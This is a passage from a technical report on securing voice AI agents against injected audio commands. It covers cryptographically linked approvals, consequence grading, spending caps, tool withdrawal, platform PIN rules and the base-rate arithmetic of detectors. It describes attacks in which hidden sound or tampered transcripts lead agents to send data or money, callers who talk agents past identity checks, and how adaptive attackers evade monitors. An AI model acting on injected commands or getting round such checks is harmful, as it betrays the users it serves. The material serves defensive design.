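The standards, which have applied since September 2019, call this dynamic linking. They also require banks to protect the displayed amount and payee from tampering. A payer can approve a batch of payments together, but the code has to match the total amount and the listed payees. The payer doesn't need a second device, but if they use one phone for everything, the bank has to guard against the phone being compromised, for example by keeping the approval software separate from other software on it.

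An agent could use the same idea for any tool call. After the user presses "approve" on their phone, the phone computes

c = MAC(k; identifier, tool, arguments, expiry time)

where k is a secret key that the phone shares with the program that runs the tools. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value calculated from a message and a key. Before running the call, the program calculates the value again from the call it is about to run. If someone has changed the recipient's address since the user approved it, the two values won't match and the program refuses. The identifier lets the program reject a second use of the same approval, and the expiry time stops an old one from being used later. The model never has the key, so nothing it hears or writes can produce a valid code.

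Krčo and colleagues' tampered recogniser added a $5,000 bank transfer to its target's speech. With dynamic linking, the user's phone would show the amount and the payee, and the user would see a payment they had never mentioned. This check doesn't depend on knowing which component added the words.

Emails are harder to handle this way than payments. Two facts cover most of what matters about a payment, and both fit on a small screen. An email has recipients, a text and perhaps several attachments, and an attacker might need to change only one line. The code can cover the whole email, because a program can compare every character, but the user will read only part of it. Dynamic linking guarantees that what runs is what the user approved, but not that they read it carefully, and people who often see such questions tend to approve them out of habit.

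The table compares how the main forms of confirmation usually work, though a careful design could improve on some of them.

| Form | What the user perceives | Can suspect audio answer? | What an approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit announcement | A short statement, if they are listening | It doesn't need to, because silence is enough | Whatever the agent is doing |
| Spoken yes or no | A spoken question, usually without all the details | Yes | Unclear unless the program links the answer to one question |
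| Fixed spoken code | A spoken question | Only if the attacker has learned the code | Any action, because the code never changes |
| Random spoken word | A spoken question and the word | Not with a fixed recording, but a live attacker can | One question, if the program accepts each word once |
| Phone button with text written by the model | Whatever the model writes | No | Possibly something other than the text describes |
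| Phone button with dynamic linking | The stored action, as far as it fits on the screen | No | One exact action |

Some users, such as drivers, can't look at a phone when the agent needs an answer, and SafeBreach's attack was best suited to drivers. If the action can wait, the application could hold the request and show it on the phone once the car has stopped. A spoken question may be the only practical choice for an urgent action, such as telling someone that the driver will be late. In that case, the application could allow only messages to existing contacts and ask the driver to repeat the contact's name, which would limit the damage if someone else answered.

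## Blocking or limiting high-consequence actions

If an application lets a driver send messages only to existing contacts, the program that sends them will block a message to an unknown address even when every other check has failed. For example, a recording may have misled the model, the judge may have approved the message, and a passenger may have said "yes". Rules like this matter most for high-consequence actions, so a developer first has to decide which actions those are.

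### Grading actions by their consequences

Four questions cover most of what a developer needs to know about an action:

- How much harm would it do if the user hadn't wanted it?
- How hard would it be to undo, and would the user notice in time?
- Does it affect anyone besides the user?
- Does it expose private data?

A simple method is to score each answer from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe) and take the highest score as the action's grade. At grade 0 the action runs. At grade 1 the application asks the user, and at grade 2 the action needs approval through an independent channel. At grade 3 the agent refuses, and the user has to perform the action by hand. The scores below are illustrative.

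| Action | Harm | Hard to undo | Reach beyond the user | Private data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Run |
| Send a message to an existing contact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ask |
| Unlock the front door | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Independent approval |
| Pay $200 to a new payee | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Independent approval |
| Email the whole calendar to an unknown address | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |

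Averaging the scores would understate the payment's risk. Its average is 1.25, which rounds down to 1 and would lead to only an ordinary question. The average is low partly because a payment reveals little private data, but that doesn't reduce the harm of losing $200.

It makes sense to refuse the calendar email but allow the payment, because the payment has a fixed amount and a bank can sometimes recover it, while nobody can take a calendar back from a stranger who has read it. Refusing the email also causes little inconvenience, since few people need to send their whole calendar to a new address by voice. Someone who often does this for work could reasonably give it a 2.

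The grade has to depend on the details of the tool call as well as the tool. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect their devices to Google Home, gives the example of a command that switches a device on or off. A developer might let it run for a light but require extra verification for a security camera. The direction of the command also matters, since unlocking a door is riskier than locking it. Circumstances matter too. For example, a lock could skip the extra verification when the user's electronic key is near the door.

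Grading each call on its own can miss harm that comes from combining calls. Reading the calendar is harmless if the contents stay with the user, and emailing a contact usually gets a grade of 1. An email with the calendar attached should get a higher grade, so the program has to track where the attachment came from.

A user may also request several actions in one sentence. According to release notes from Google (2026), its home assistant can lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast from a single command. If someone adds "and unlock the door", the application should run the harmless parts and hold the unlock command. The same release notes describe automations that start when a camera detects a particular event. Creating an automation that unlocks a door should get at least as high a grade as unlocking it directly, because the automation may unlock the door many times.

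### Limits that code can enforce

The strictest limit is to withhold a tool altogether. As of April 2026, Google did this in the Gemini phone app, which couldn't complete any action on a security device that required a PIN. For actions such as unlocking a door, the app opened the Google Home app or gave the user a link to it. A recording can't make the model use a tool it doesn't have, but the protection fails if another available tool can do the same thing.

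Blocking a feature also takes it away from people who used it legitimately. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a post on the forum of device maker Wyze, Joe says he used to unlock his door from the car as he pulled into the driveway. Google's assistant asked for his PIN and then opened the lock. After the change to Gemini he could no longer do this, and the automatic unlocking he tried instead was "very hit or miss".

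A restriction can also push people towards a less restricted product. For example, a Pixel Watch owner couldn't open a garage door through Gemini. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, moralesvicente, a "Community Specialist" on Google's Nest forum, suggested using the Google Home app or switching the watch back to Google Assistant, which still supported such actions.

Google explains its restriction by saying that home controls are for convenience, and that people shouldn't rely on Gemini where a device's failure to start or stop could injure someone. Injected commands may therefore not be the main reason for the restriction, though the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took an earlier version of it as a sign that Google had considered them "at least a bit". Refusing an action can also do harm, so an agent should usually make it easier to turn a heater off or freeze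 a bank account than to turn the heater on or unfreeze the account.

A narrower limit keeps the tool but restricts who can receive anything through it. Before sending an email, the program compares every address with a list of permitted recipients, and it blocks the calendar email because the stranger isn't on the list. The agent must not be able to add to the list on its own, or an injected command could add the stranger first. This check also doesn't catch messages sent to the wrong person on the list. The Echo in Portland sent a family's conversation to someone in the customer's contacts, so a rule that allowed all contacts would not have stopped it.

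For payments, a developer can cap the amount. A cap on each payment isn't enough, because an agent can make many small ones. The program should allow a payment of *x* only if

x ≤ c and S + x ≤ D

where *c* is the most the agent can spend at once, *S* is what it has already spent that day, and *D* is the most it can spend in a day. With a cap of $50 per payment and no daily total, 100 payments would add up to $5,000, the same amount as the transfer that Krčo and colleagues' tampered recogniser requested. A daily total of $100 would limit the loss to $100 a day.

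A limit on the number of calls serves a different purpose. AEGIS, the gate from Yuan and colleagues that scans tool calls for risky patterns, limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. That should stop a runaway agent from overloading a server, but it would still allow all 100 of those $50 payments within a minute.

Delaying an action gives the user time to cancel it. The application could hold an outgoing email for ten minutes and show a notice on the user's phone. This works only if the user sees the notice, and the Portland family had no idea anything was wrong until the recipient called. If nobody responds, it's therefore safer to cancel a serious action than to run it. Delay is also useless for unlocking a door, since the person outside wants it open now.

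### Withdrawing tools after the recording arrives

These limits apply throughout a session, but a developer can also start the agent with a full set of tools and remove some once untrusted audio enters the context. The application sets a marker in its own memory when the audio arrives, and its code then rejects calls to a chosen list of tools. Nothing the model writes can clear the marker.

In the invented example, the application sets the marker when the user uploads the meeting recording, before the model processes any of it. The agent can still write the summary. If hidden sound makes it propose the calendar email, the program rejects the call without having to judge whether the email fits the request or whether the recording has been altered.

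The table applies this rule to the four tools that the AudioHijack researchers gave their models, plus one for creating calendar events.

| Tool | After the recording arrives | Legitimate request that the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Still available, because the agent can't send the contents anywhere | None |
| Search the web | Withdrawn, because a search can carry private data out | "Look up the supplier they mentioned" |
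| Download a file | Withdrawn | "Get the report they were discussing" |
| Send an email | Withdrawn | "Email the summary to the team" |
| Create a calendar event | Withdrawn | "Book the follow-up for Tuesday" |

Users naturally ask for these things after a meeting, so the rule makes the agent much less useful. The application can restore some of that usefulness by showing the summary on screen with a "send" button. The user chooses the recipients, and ordinary code sends the text exactly as shown. The user still has to read the summary, because content in a recording can still lead to a false statement or a phishing link in it, even when the agent's tools have been withdrawn.

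The tools should stay unavailable even if the user changes the subject, because the recording is still in the context. They can return when the user starts a new session without the recording. If a new copy of the model takes over the session and receives a summary of the conversation, as happens in OpenAI's GPT-Live, the marker should carry over, because the summary may contain material from the recording.

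This rule suits uploaded files much better than open microphones. In a room with a television and several people, untrusted audio arrives almost constantly, so the agent would soon be able to do little except control the lamp. A milder rule would raise every action graded above 0 by one grade. Emailing the summary to a colleague would then need a button press instead of a spoken answer, and the $200 payment would have to wait for a new session, but the agent could still control the lamp. Nobody seems to have tested how much less protection this version would provide.

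### What the platforms require

Google's rules for connected devices come close to a published grading scheme. As of April 2026, a company that wanted Google to certify its integration had to require a PIN for these voice commands:

- Unlocking a lock.
- Disarming an alarm, or cancelling a disarm.
- Opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window.
- Switching a camera on or off.
- Restarting a router, updating its software or changing its network controls.

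Google specifies a spoken yes or no as the type of challenge for locking a door or arming an alarm. It requires one when someone changes the temperature on an air conditioner in Japan. Its example of turning on the lights involves no challenge.

The device company's service, rather than the assistant, checks the PIN, so a misled model can't skip it. When the assistant sends the command, the service replies that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks the user for it, then sends the command again with the answer. After too many wrong attempts, the service can have the assistant direct the user to the device's own app.

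A rule based on device type depends on how the company registered the device. In SafeBreach's demonstrations, Gemini opened a connected window after the user said "yes", even though Google requires a PIN for windows. Perhaps the device was registered as something else, such as a shutter, or had never gone through certification.

In April 2026, Google Assistant would unlock a door with a PIN, but the Gemini phone app wouldn't unlock it at all. A third product, Gemini for Home, is replacing Assistant on Google's speakers, and a household that switches can't go back. As of August 2026, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists smart home controls among the free features but doesn't explain how the assistant handles actions that need a PIN, so owners would have to test this on their own locks.

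Gemini for Home lets household managers limit camera history searches to people whose voices it recognises, or open them to everyone, including guests and children. The restriction keeps a visitor from casually asking about the recordings, but a copy of a family member's voice might get past it.

Amazon's Alexa needed only a spoken "yes" to make a purchase in tests by Esposito and colleagues. Those tests came before Amazon rebuilt the assistant, so they can't show which purchases or locks need a code in late 2026.

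Kits for building voice agents mostly leave the developer to grade how consequential each action is. OpenAI's approval requests for external tools and Google's practice of leaving execution to the developer's code both let the application refuse a tool call, but the developer has to write the rules for when to refuse.

Microsoft offers a more centralised approach for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Before an agent uses a tool or searches its stored documents, Copilot Studio sends details of the planned step to Microsoft Defender, a security service, which allows or blocks it. The details include the arguments, the results of earlier steps and information about the user.

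Microsoft describes three scenarios. In the first, an email that looks like an invoice contains instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and send it to the attacker, and Defender blocks the search. In the second, an altered document leads the agent to read a confidential file and try to email it out. Defender blocks the email, but only after the agent has read the file. In the third, someone questions a public chatbot to find out what it can do. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls, which is similar to withdrawing tools after untrusted audio arrives.

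All three scenarios involve text, and Microsoft gives no detection or false alarm rates. Defender also has to classify each step as suspicious or not, so it can make errors that a fixed list of recipients can't. A developer could use both, so that the list catches some of what Defender misses.

### Callers who tried to talk agents round

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested what happens when a company limits the data that a voice agent can see. (Their Aegis is a method for attacking voice agents to find their weaknesses, and is unrelated to the gate of the same name.) They built simulated agents for a bank's call centre, an IT support desk and a delivery dispatch company. Each agent had to verify the caller's identity before providing a service.

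The attacks came from callers speaking openly, not from hidden sound. GPT-4o played the caller, using five personas, including an impatient customer and someone pretending to work for the company. It had ten attempts with each persona and up to ten turns per conversation. A language model then judged from the transcript whether the agent had complied with the request.

The researchers ran the tests on seven models from 2024 and 2025. In one version, the agent could read the customer records directly. In the other, it could only query a program that held the records and returned limited results. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the models.

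| What the caller tried to do | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gain privileges they shouldn't have | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time or resources | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The two zeros are the study's most useful result. An agent that can read a customer's security answer might reveal it or accept a guess that is nearly right. If a program checks the answer instead, the agent can't do either. The restriction wouldn't stop a caller who had stolen the right answer. Human callers also got past the identity check more often than automated ones, but that comparison used the results for direct access, so it's unclear whether people would also fail against the restricted version.

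Attempts to gain extra privileges, such as persuading a bank's agent to raise a credit limit or ignore a daily transfer cap, succeeded less often on every model, but some still worked. After the researchers restricted the data, planting false instructions worked more often on five of the seven models and less often on the two Qwen models. Some of these changes are only a few percentage points. According to the paper, each figure is based on 50 conversations, but 50 yes-or-no results can't produce a rate such as 10.4%, so small differences are weak evidence.

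Li and colleagues conclude that restricting access to data isn't enough, and recommend adding policy enforcement and monitoring of the agent's behaviour. The results support this, but they don't show that firm limits on actions would also fail. The researchers put the companies' policies in the agent's written instructions, which a persuasive caller can try to talk the agent into ignoring. If the transfer program enforced the daily cap, a transfer over the cap would fail even if the agent agreed to make it.

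The bank agent's instructions also prohibited it from sending customers elsewhere or refusing to help. This probably made it more compliant than a cautious bank would want, although the instructions also required it to follow policies strictly.

The high figures for wasted resources are less alarming than they sound, because they are based partly on how often the agent engaged with questions unrelated to its job. Answering such questions costs the company money, but a limit on call length would contain the cost. This behaviour belongs at the bottom of a scheme that grades actions by consequence, far below an unauthorised transfer.

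### Whether the model or the application should stop the attack

Microsoft, quoted in Futurism, responded to the AudioHijack research by pointing to protections that developers can add around a model. On this view, the application should prevent harm even if the model sometimes follows a hidden command.

The AudioHijack researchers focus more on the model itself, arguing that reliable detection requires examining its internal activity, such as where its attention goes. In their tests, a warning in the prompt and a check of the model's own response both did badly. Meng Chen, who led the work, told IEEE Spectrum that "single-point defenses" struggle because it is very hard for models to distinguish the user's intention from the attack.

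Microsoft's position is stronger for actions that need a tool. The researchers didn't test recipient lists, spending caps or tool withdrawal, none of which depends on the model recognising an attack. Their detector, which examines the model's internals, found only 69% of altered recordings when the attacker knew about it, so it shouldn't be the only protection for a bank account.

But an application's limits don't prevent a false summary, and they protect users only if the developer sets them up. For many products, only the provider can check the model's internal workings, while the developer knows which recipients and amounts are reasonable. Microsoft publishes the Phi-4 model and sells access to it, so it could do much to support both internal checks and application limits. It could also repeat the researchers' test of its agent with its recommended protections switched on, and publish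 how many of the unwanted tool calls still ran.

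## How often the checks err, and when asking is worth it

Developers could learn what Microsoft's protections miss from a count of the unwanted tool calls that still ran. They would also need to know how often the protections interfere with legitimate requests. Because legitimate requests are probably far more common than injected ones, even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones, which affects when an agent should ask the user.

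### How little a flag proves

When Voxtral-Mini judged its own responses, Chen and colleagues found a detection rate of 0.28 and a false alarm rate of 0.04. Both rates cover several kinds of misbehaviour, so the rates for tool calls alone may differ. Suppose that 1 command in 10,000 is injected, though the real rate is unknown.

Among 10,000 commands, the check would then raise on average

- 1 × 0.28 = 0.28 true alarms
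- 9,999 × 0.04 ≈ 400 false alarms

Someone who investigated every alarm would go through about 1,400 of them for each real one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged command is injected is

P(injected, given a flag) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here, the probability that a flagged command was injected is about 0.0007, or 7 in 10,000. That is up from 1 in 10,000 before the check, because the check flags injected commands seven times as often as legitimate ones (0.28 / 0.04). The probability is still tiny because injected commands are so rare. If a command passes the check, the probability that it was injected falls slightly, to about 0.75 in 10,000.

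*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this calculation to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If the software detected every break-in and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Detecting 70% of break-ins instead would lower that share only to 58%. If the software still detected every break-in but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

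False alarms are the main limitation for the voice agent too. If the check caught every injected command but had the same false alarm rate, a flagged command would still have only a 0.25% chance of being injected. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.04% would raise that chance to 6.5%, even if the check still missed 72% of injected commands.

Detectors for text-based agents can have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector that ranks injected text above harmless text almost perfectly. If 10% of inputs were attacks, 89% of its alarms would be real, but only 7% would be if 1 input in 1,000 were an attack.

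Standard tests can hide this because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations and finds that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the samples in mixed test sets. It also tests AlignmentCheck, a published plausibility check in which a language model judges the agent's actions without reading the outside material.

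AlignmentCheck ranked attacks well, with an AUC of 0.930. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten alerts from the version that ran on an open model would be real, which implies that an alert multiplied the odds of an attack by only about five. This figure is for whole sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with Voxtral-Mini's factor of seven, but a much larger judge evidently doesn't solve the base-rate problem.

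False alarms also depend on how many legitimate requests resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, between 3.9% and 11.7% of one trained detector's alerts were real, depending on how many harmless sessions looked like attacks. A household whose members often change the subject or talk over each other would probably cause more false alarms than the average from tidy test recordings.

Published detection rates can also be optimistic because of how the threshold was chosen. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1% false alarm rate, but sets the threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a real product has to choose its threshold in advance.

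### The price of a question

An alarm that is almost certainly false can still justify a question if the possible harm is large enough. Four quantities determine whether it does:

- *p* is the probability that the user doesn't want the action.
- *H* is the harm if an unwanted action runs.
- *C* is the cost of asking, including the user's time.
- *m* is the chance that the user wrongly approves an unwanted action.

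If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pH. If it asks, it always incurs the cost C, and some unwanted actions still run because the user approves them, so the expected loss is C + pmH. Asking is therefore cheaper when C + pmH < pH, which gives

p > C / ((1 − m)H)

Suppose a question costs 5 cents, which is about nine seconds of the user's time at $20 an hour. Suppose also that an unwanted payment would lose the user $500, and that the user wrongly approves one unwanted payment in five when asked. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that the payment is unwanted exceeds 0.05 / (0.8 × 500), or 1 in 8,000. This means it should ask even when it is 99.9% sure that the user wants the payment.

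If the harm is only 10 cents, as it might be for turning on a lamp, the agent should act without asking unless the chance that the action is unwanted exceeds 62.5%. If the harm is below 6.25 cents, asking is never worthwhile, because the question costs more than it could save.

### Adding the check to the rule

Now suppose that 1 in 10,000 payment requests is injected and each would cost the user $500. Without a check, the agent shouldn't ask, because that probability is just below the threshold of 1 in 8,000. A flag raises the probability to about 7 in 10,000, so the agent asks about flagged payments and makes the rest without asking. The check fails to flag 72% of injected payments, so those go through. The user also wrongly approves a fifth of the injected payments that are flagged, which brings the total to about 78%.

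At this base rate, that policy has the lowest expected cost of the three in the table, even though it sounds like a poor safeguard. The figures cover 10,000 payments and include both the cost of questions and the losses from injected payments.

| Share of payments that are injected | Never ask | Ask only when flagged | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $59 | $510 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $408 | $600 |
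| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,900 | $1,500 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a payment that passes the check has a 7.5 in 10,000 chance of being injected, which is six times the threshold for asking, so the agent should ask every time, whether or not the payment is flagged. At 1 in 100,000, even a flagged payment is too unlikely to be injected to justify a question. The check affects what the agent should do only when the base rate is between about 1 in 56,000 and 1 in 6,000.

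A developer probably doesn't know the base rate that precisely, but can still compare the costs of being wrong. Asking every time costs $192 more than asking only about flagged payments if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, but saves $2,400 if it is 1 in 1,000. A developer who thought these two rates equally likely should have the agent ask about every $500 payment.

The base rate of injection must also be specific to the action, because it can be very different from the rate for all commands. Suppose 10,000 commands include two requests to email a user's whole calendar to an unknown address, one made by the user and the other injected. The base rate for that action is then 50%. This supports a fixed rule for such emails, because they are suspicious enough even without a flag from the check.

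### What it costs to refuse

A developer could also block flagged actions outright, but this does more harm when the flag is wrong. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false alarms interrupt legitimate work, make people trust the safeguard less, and add operating costs.

Suppose the cost of refusing a legitimate payment, *B*, is $5, for the trouble of making the payment another way. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, blocking every flagged payment would cost about 400 × $5 = $2,000 per 10,000 payments and prevent an average of 0.28 × $500 = $140 in losses.

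Refusing is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)B < C + pmH, or

p > (B − C) / (B + mH)

With these figures, the threshold for refusing is about 4.7%, or 1 in 21. The agent should make the payment when p is below 1 in 8,000, ask when it is between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 21, and refuse above that. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag would have to multiply the odds of an injected payment by about 500 to justify refusal, but Voxtral-Mini's flag multiplies them by seven. A developer with a check of that quality should use it to decide when to ask and rely on fixed rules for refusals.

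### Thresholds in dialogue research

This method comes from research on what a spoken dialogue system should do when it may have misheard. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) considered four options: accepting what the system thinks it heard, confirming it implicitly, confirming it explicitly, or rejecting it. The best choice has the lowest expected cost, given the probability that the system heard correctly.

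Earlier work had relied on users to assign values to the outcomes. Skantze estimated the costs from 2,007 utterances by 16 people using a system that guided pedestrians through a simulated city. He measured cost in syllables because the total number spoken by the user and the system best predicted user satisfaction in his data.

The right confidence threshold depended heavily on what the user was talking about. If the system wrongly thought the user could see a mailbox, correcting the mistake would take about 76 extra syllables. Correcting a misheard destination would take about 262. By Skantze's figures, the system should accept "mailbox" without comment if it is at least 83% sure, but a destination such as an ATM only if it is about 96% sure. Asking was never worthwhile for a minor detail, the number of storeys in a building.

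In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) also estimated the costs of errors from data. They used conversations with a conference-room booking system to set a separate rejection threshold for each dialogue state, because the same recognition error can do more damage in one state than in another. A voice agent likewise needs different thresholds for controlling a lamp and making a bank transfer.

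But Skantze's model can't be applied unchanged to injected commands, because it leaves out the chance that a user who is asked about a misheard phrase will wrongly confirm it. This effectively sets m to zero. For the $500 payment, that would make the threshold 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 8,000. The difference is small, but it grows quickly if users say yes to most questions without thinking. At m = 0.9, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000, and at the assumed base rate the agent wouldn't ask even about a flagged payment.

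Skantze did include the opposite mistake. When the system asked about something it had heard correctly, users failed to confirm it 33% of the time. If *r* is the chance that the user fails to approve an action they want, the rule for asking becomes

p > (C + rB) / ((1 − m)H + rB)

With r = 0.01, the threshold for the payment doubles to about 1 in 4,000. With Skantze's r of 0.33, it rises to about 1 in 236, and again the agent shouldn't ask about a flagged payment. Skantze's system asked very short questions such as "Red?", which users often didn't recognise as questions, so poor wording can make an otherwise useful check worthless. A clear prompt on a phone should do much better.

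Implicit confirmation did even worse, because users failed to correct a wrong guess 82% of the time. *The cost of errors in a spoken language system* (Hirschman and Pao, 1993) had reported that users detected misunderstandings in over 85% of cases. The systems were different, and users may notice an error without correcting it, in which case an agent that treats silence as consent would still act on the error.

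A more recent paper, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), models several agents whose questions compete for one user's attention. It treats the interruption, the time to answer and the delay while the agent waits as separate drawbacks of asking. In the model, an agent can also look for the answer itself and withdraw its question if it finds one.

They proved that no policy that looks at each task's state in isolation can be optimal, because answering one question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, their method cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Asking early, while the agent still had other work to do, was sometimes better than waiting. For example, an agent summarising a meeting could ask, before it starts writing, who should receive the email. But the model assumes that every answer is correct, so it too leaves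 out wrong approvals.

### When two checks make the same mistake

A developer with a weak judge might add a second check. If each check misses 20% of injected commands and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Independence here means that a miss by one check says nothing about whether the other will miss the same command. Without that assumption, the calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

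If the second check fails on every command that gets past the first, both miss 20%, and the second adds no protection.

Two checks can tend to miss the same injected commands even if neither influences the other, because some commands are hard for both. Commands that fit the conversation, for example, are hard for any judge that reads the conversation. Suppose half of all injected commands are easy and both checks catch all of them, while each check independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each check then misses 20% of all injected commands. Multiplying those rates suggests that 4% would get past both checks, but the actual figure is 8%, because 16% of the hard commands get past both.

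A second judge can add nothing if it sees the same context as the first. If a tampered speech recogniser has added a request for a bank transfer to the transcript, using judges from two different companies won't help, because both will judge correctly from the same false transcript.

A shared model can cause a similar problem, as may have happened when Voxtral-Mini judged its own responses. In one part of this test, Chen and colleagues avoided assuming independence by counting an attack as successful only if it both produced the misbehaviour and got past the judge. Developers who combine checks should likewise measure them together.

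Task Shield's results on the Slack tasks allow a rough test of whether the two checks err independently. Of 105 attacks, 60 succeeded with no check, 5 when Jia and colleagues checked only incoming text, 8 when they checked only tool calls, and 1 when they checked both. If the checks' errors were independent, about 60 × 5/60 × 8/60 = 0.67 attacks should have succeeded against both. The result fits independence even though both checks used the same model, perhaps because they examined different things. But one attack is too few to be sure, and these attacks weren't designed to get past either check.

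An injected command that fits the conversation is more likely to get past the judge, and the user is probably more likely to approve it too. A value of m measured on obviously strange requests would then be too low for these commands, which matter most.

If the agent acts on an alarm from either check, false alarms accumulate. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 4% of legitimate commands will together flag 7.84%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a combination of detectors for AI-generated images that had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of one of its members. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, but only 13% of the combination's.

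Requiring both checks to agree has the opposite effect. With two independent checks as good as Voxtral-Mini's, false alarms would fall to 0.16% and detection to 7.84%. Updating p after each result works better. If both checks flag a payment and their errors are independent, the odds rise 49-fold, which takes a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The agent should certainly ask at that level, but it is still below the 1 in 21 needed to refuse.

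Running one check many times also makes a false alarm more likely. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that examines a document in overlapping pieces and flags the whole document if it flags any piece. With a false alarm rate of *f* per piece and *N* pieces, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, assuming independent errors. At 1% per piece, the detector would falsely flag a 2,000-word document with 402 pieces 98% of the time. By the same formula, a check with a 4% false alarm rate per tool call would raise at least one false alarm in 56% of voice-agent sessions with 20 tool calls.

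### Attackers who choose

The calculations above treat the detection rate as a fixed probability, but an attacker can influence it. Suppose a check catches 56% of one kind of injected payment and none of another. In a test with equal numbers of both, the detection rate would be 28%. An attacker who had practised on the product would use the second kind, and the check would catch none of those payments.

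The attention-based detector from Chen and colleagues caught 93% of altered recordings, but only 69% when the attacker knew about it. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time without the detector. The detector would miss 7% of those successes, so 5.6% of all attempts would still succeed. An attack adapted to evade the detector might work only 70% of the time, but the detector would miss 31% of those successes, so about 22% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who could make five such attempts would have about a 71% chance of at least one success, if the results were independent.

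Average rates can also mislead when only the agent's surroundings change. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of agent behaviour and tested them on another. None did better than chance at ranking attacks above harmless sessions, although one scored an AUC of 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark. AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either benchmark, still scored 0.930. Comparing actions with the user's request therefore seems to carry over better than learning what attacks on particular tools look like. But only one of the eleven evaluations they reviewed tested attackers who adapt, so a check that handles new tools well may still fail against a determined attacker.

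The base rate can also change. If attackers learn that an agent is easy to mislead, they will probably target it more often, and a threshold based on last year's rate will make the agent ask too rarely. For large payments, it is safer to calculate the threshold using the lowest detection rate found for any realistic attack and a base rate above the best estimate.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule would have the agent ask about a flagged payment only if it was over $89, and about an unflagged one only if it was over $833. As with spending caps, many payments below these amounts could add up, so the developer should set H to the day's running total, including the proposed payment. A series of $80 payments would then eventually lead to a question even if the check flagged none of them.

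## What the checks cost the user in time and attention

In the payment example, each question cost 5 cents, which stood for about nine seconds of the user's time. That is a long time in a conversation, and a judge or a second recogniser can add silence even when the agent asks nothing. Questions also use up attention, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may not listen properly to the question that matters. Voice-agent benchmarks now measure delay in some detail but provide much less information about attention.

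### How long people will wait

*Wait for It* (2026), a paper on delays in virtual-reality agents, gives an average gap of about 0.24 seconds between turns in spoken English. It also repeats an older claim that listeners take any gap over 0.2 seconds as hesitation or confusion. If that were strictly true, listeners would take even the average gap that way, so neither number is a usable limit for an agent.

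Designers usually aim for a delay of less than a second. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, sets a target of about half a second for a language model to begin its reply. The target comes from research on how people take turns and doesn't show that users give up after half a second. It also covers only the language model. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a medical voice agent whose designers choose a total delay and divide it between detecting that the caller has finished, recognising the speech, running the language model, calling tools and producing the reply. A safety check would have to fit within the same total.

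According to *Wait for It*, many users of interactive systems in general find a delay unacceptable at about two seconds. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) summarises earlier research in which long delays frustrated users and reduced their trust.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Paid participants held live calls with two unnamed agents on the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, and chose the one they preferred. The company, which compares AI models, turned the votes into Elo ratings. Agents that started speaking sooner generally had higher ratings. The top agent, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, took 0.96 seconds to start speaking and scored 1,046, while OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.14 seconds and scored 914. On the usual Elo scale, that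 gap in ratings means about 68% of participants would prefer the Gemini agent.

A fifth of a second probably doesn't explain all of that, since the preferred agents also tended to sound more natural. One large exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with more reasoning switched on, which came second in the ratings although Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists it at 2.99 seconds. The Chinese edition, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, explains that the company times agents on a set of spoken reasoning problems, so this one may well have answered faster in ordinary calls. The results support making agents quick but don't show how long a delay people will tolerate.

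### How long agents take already

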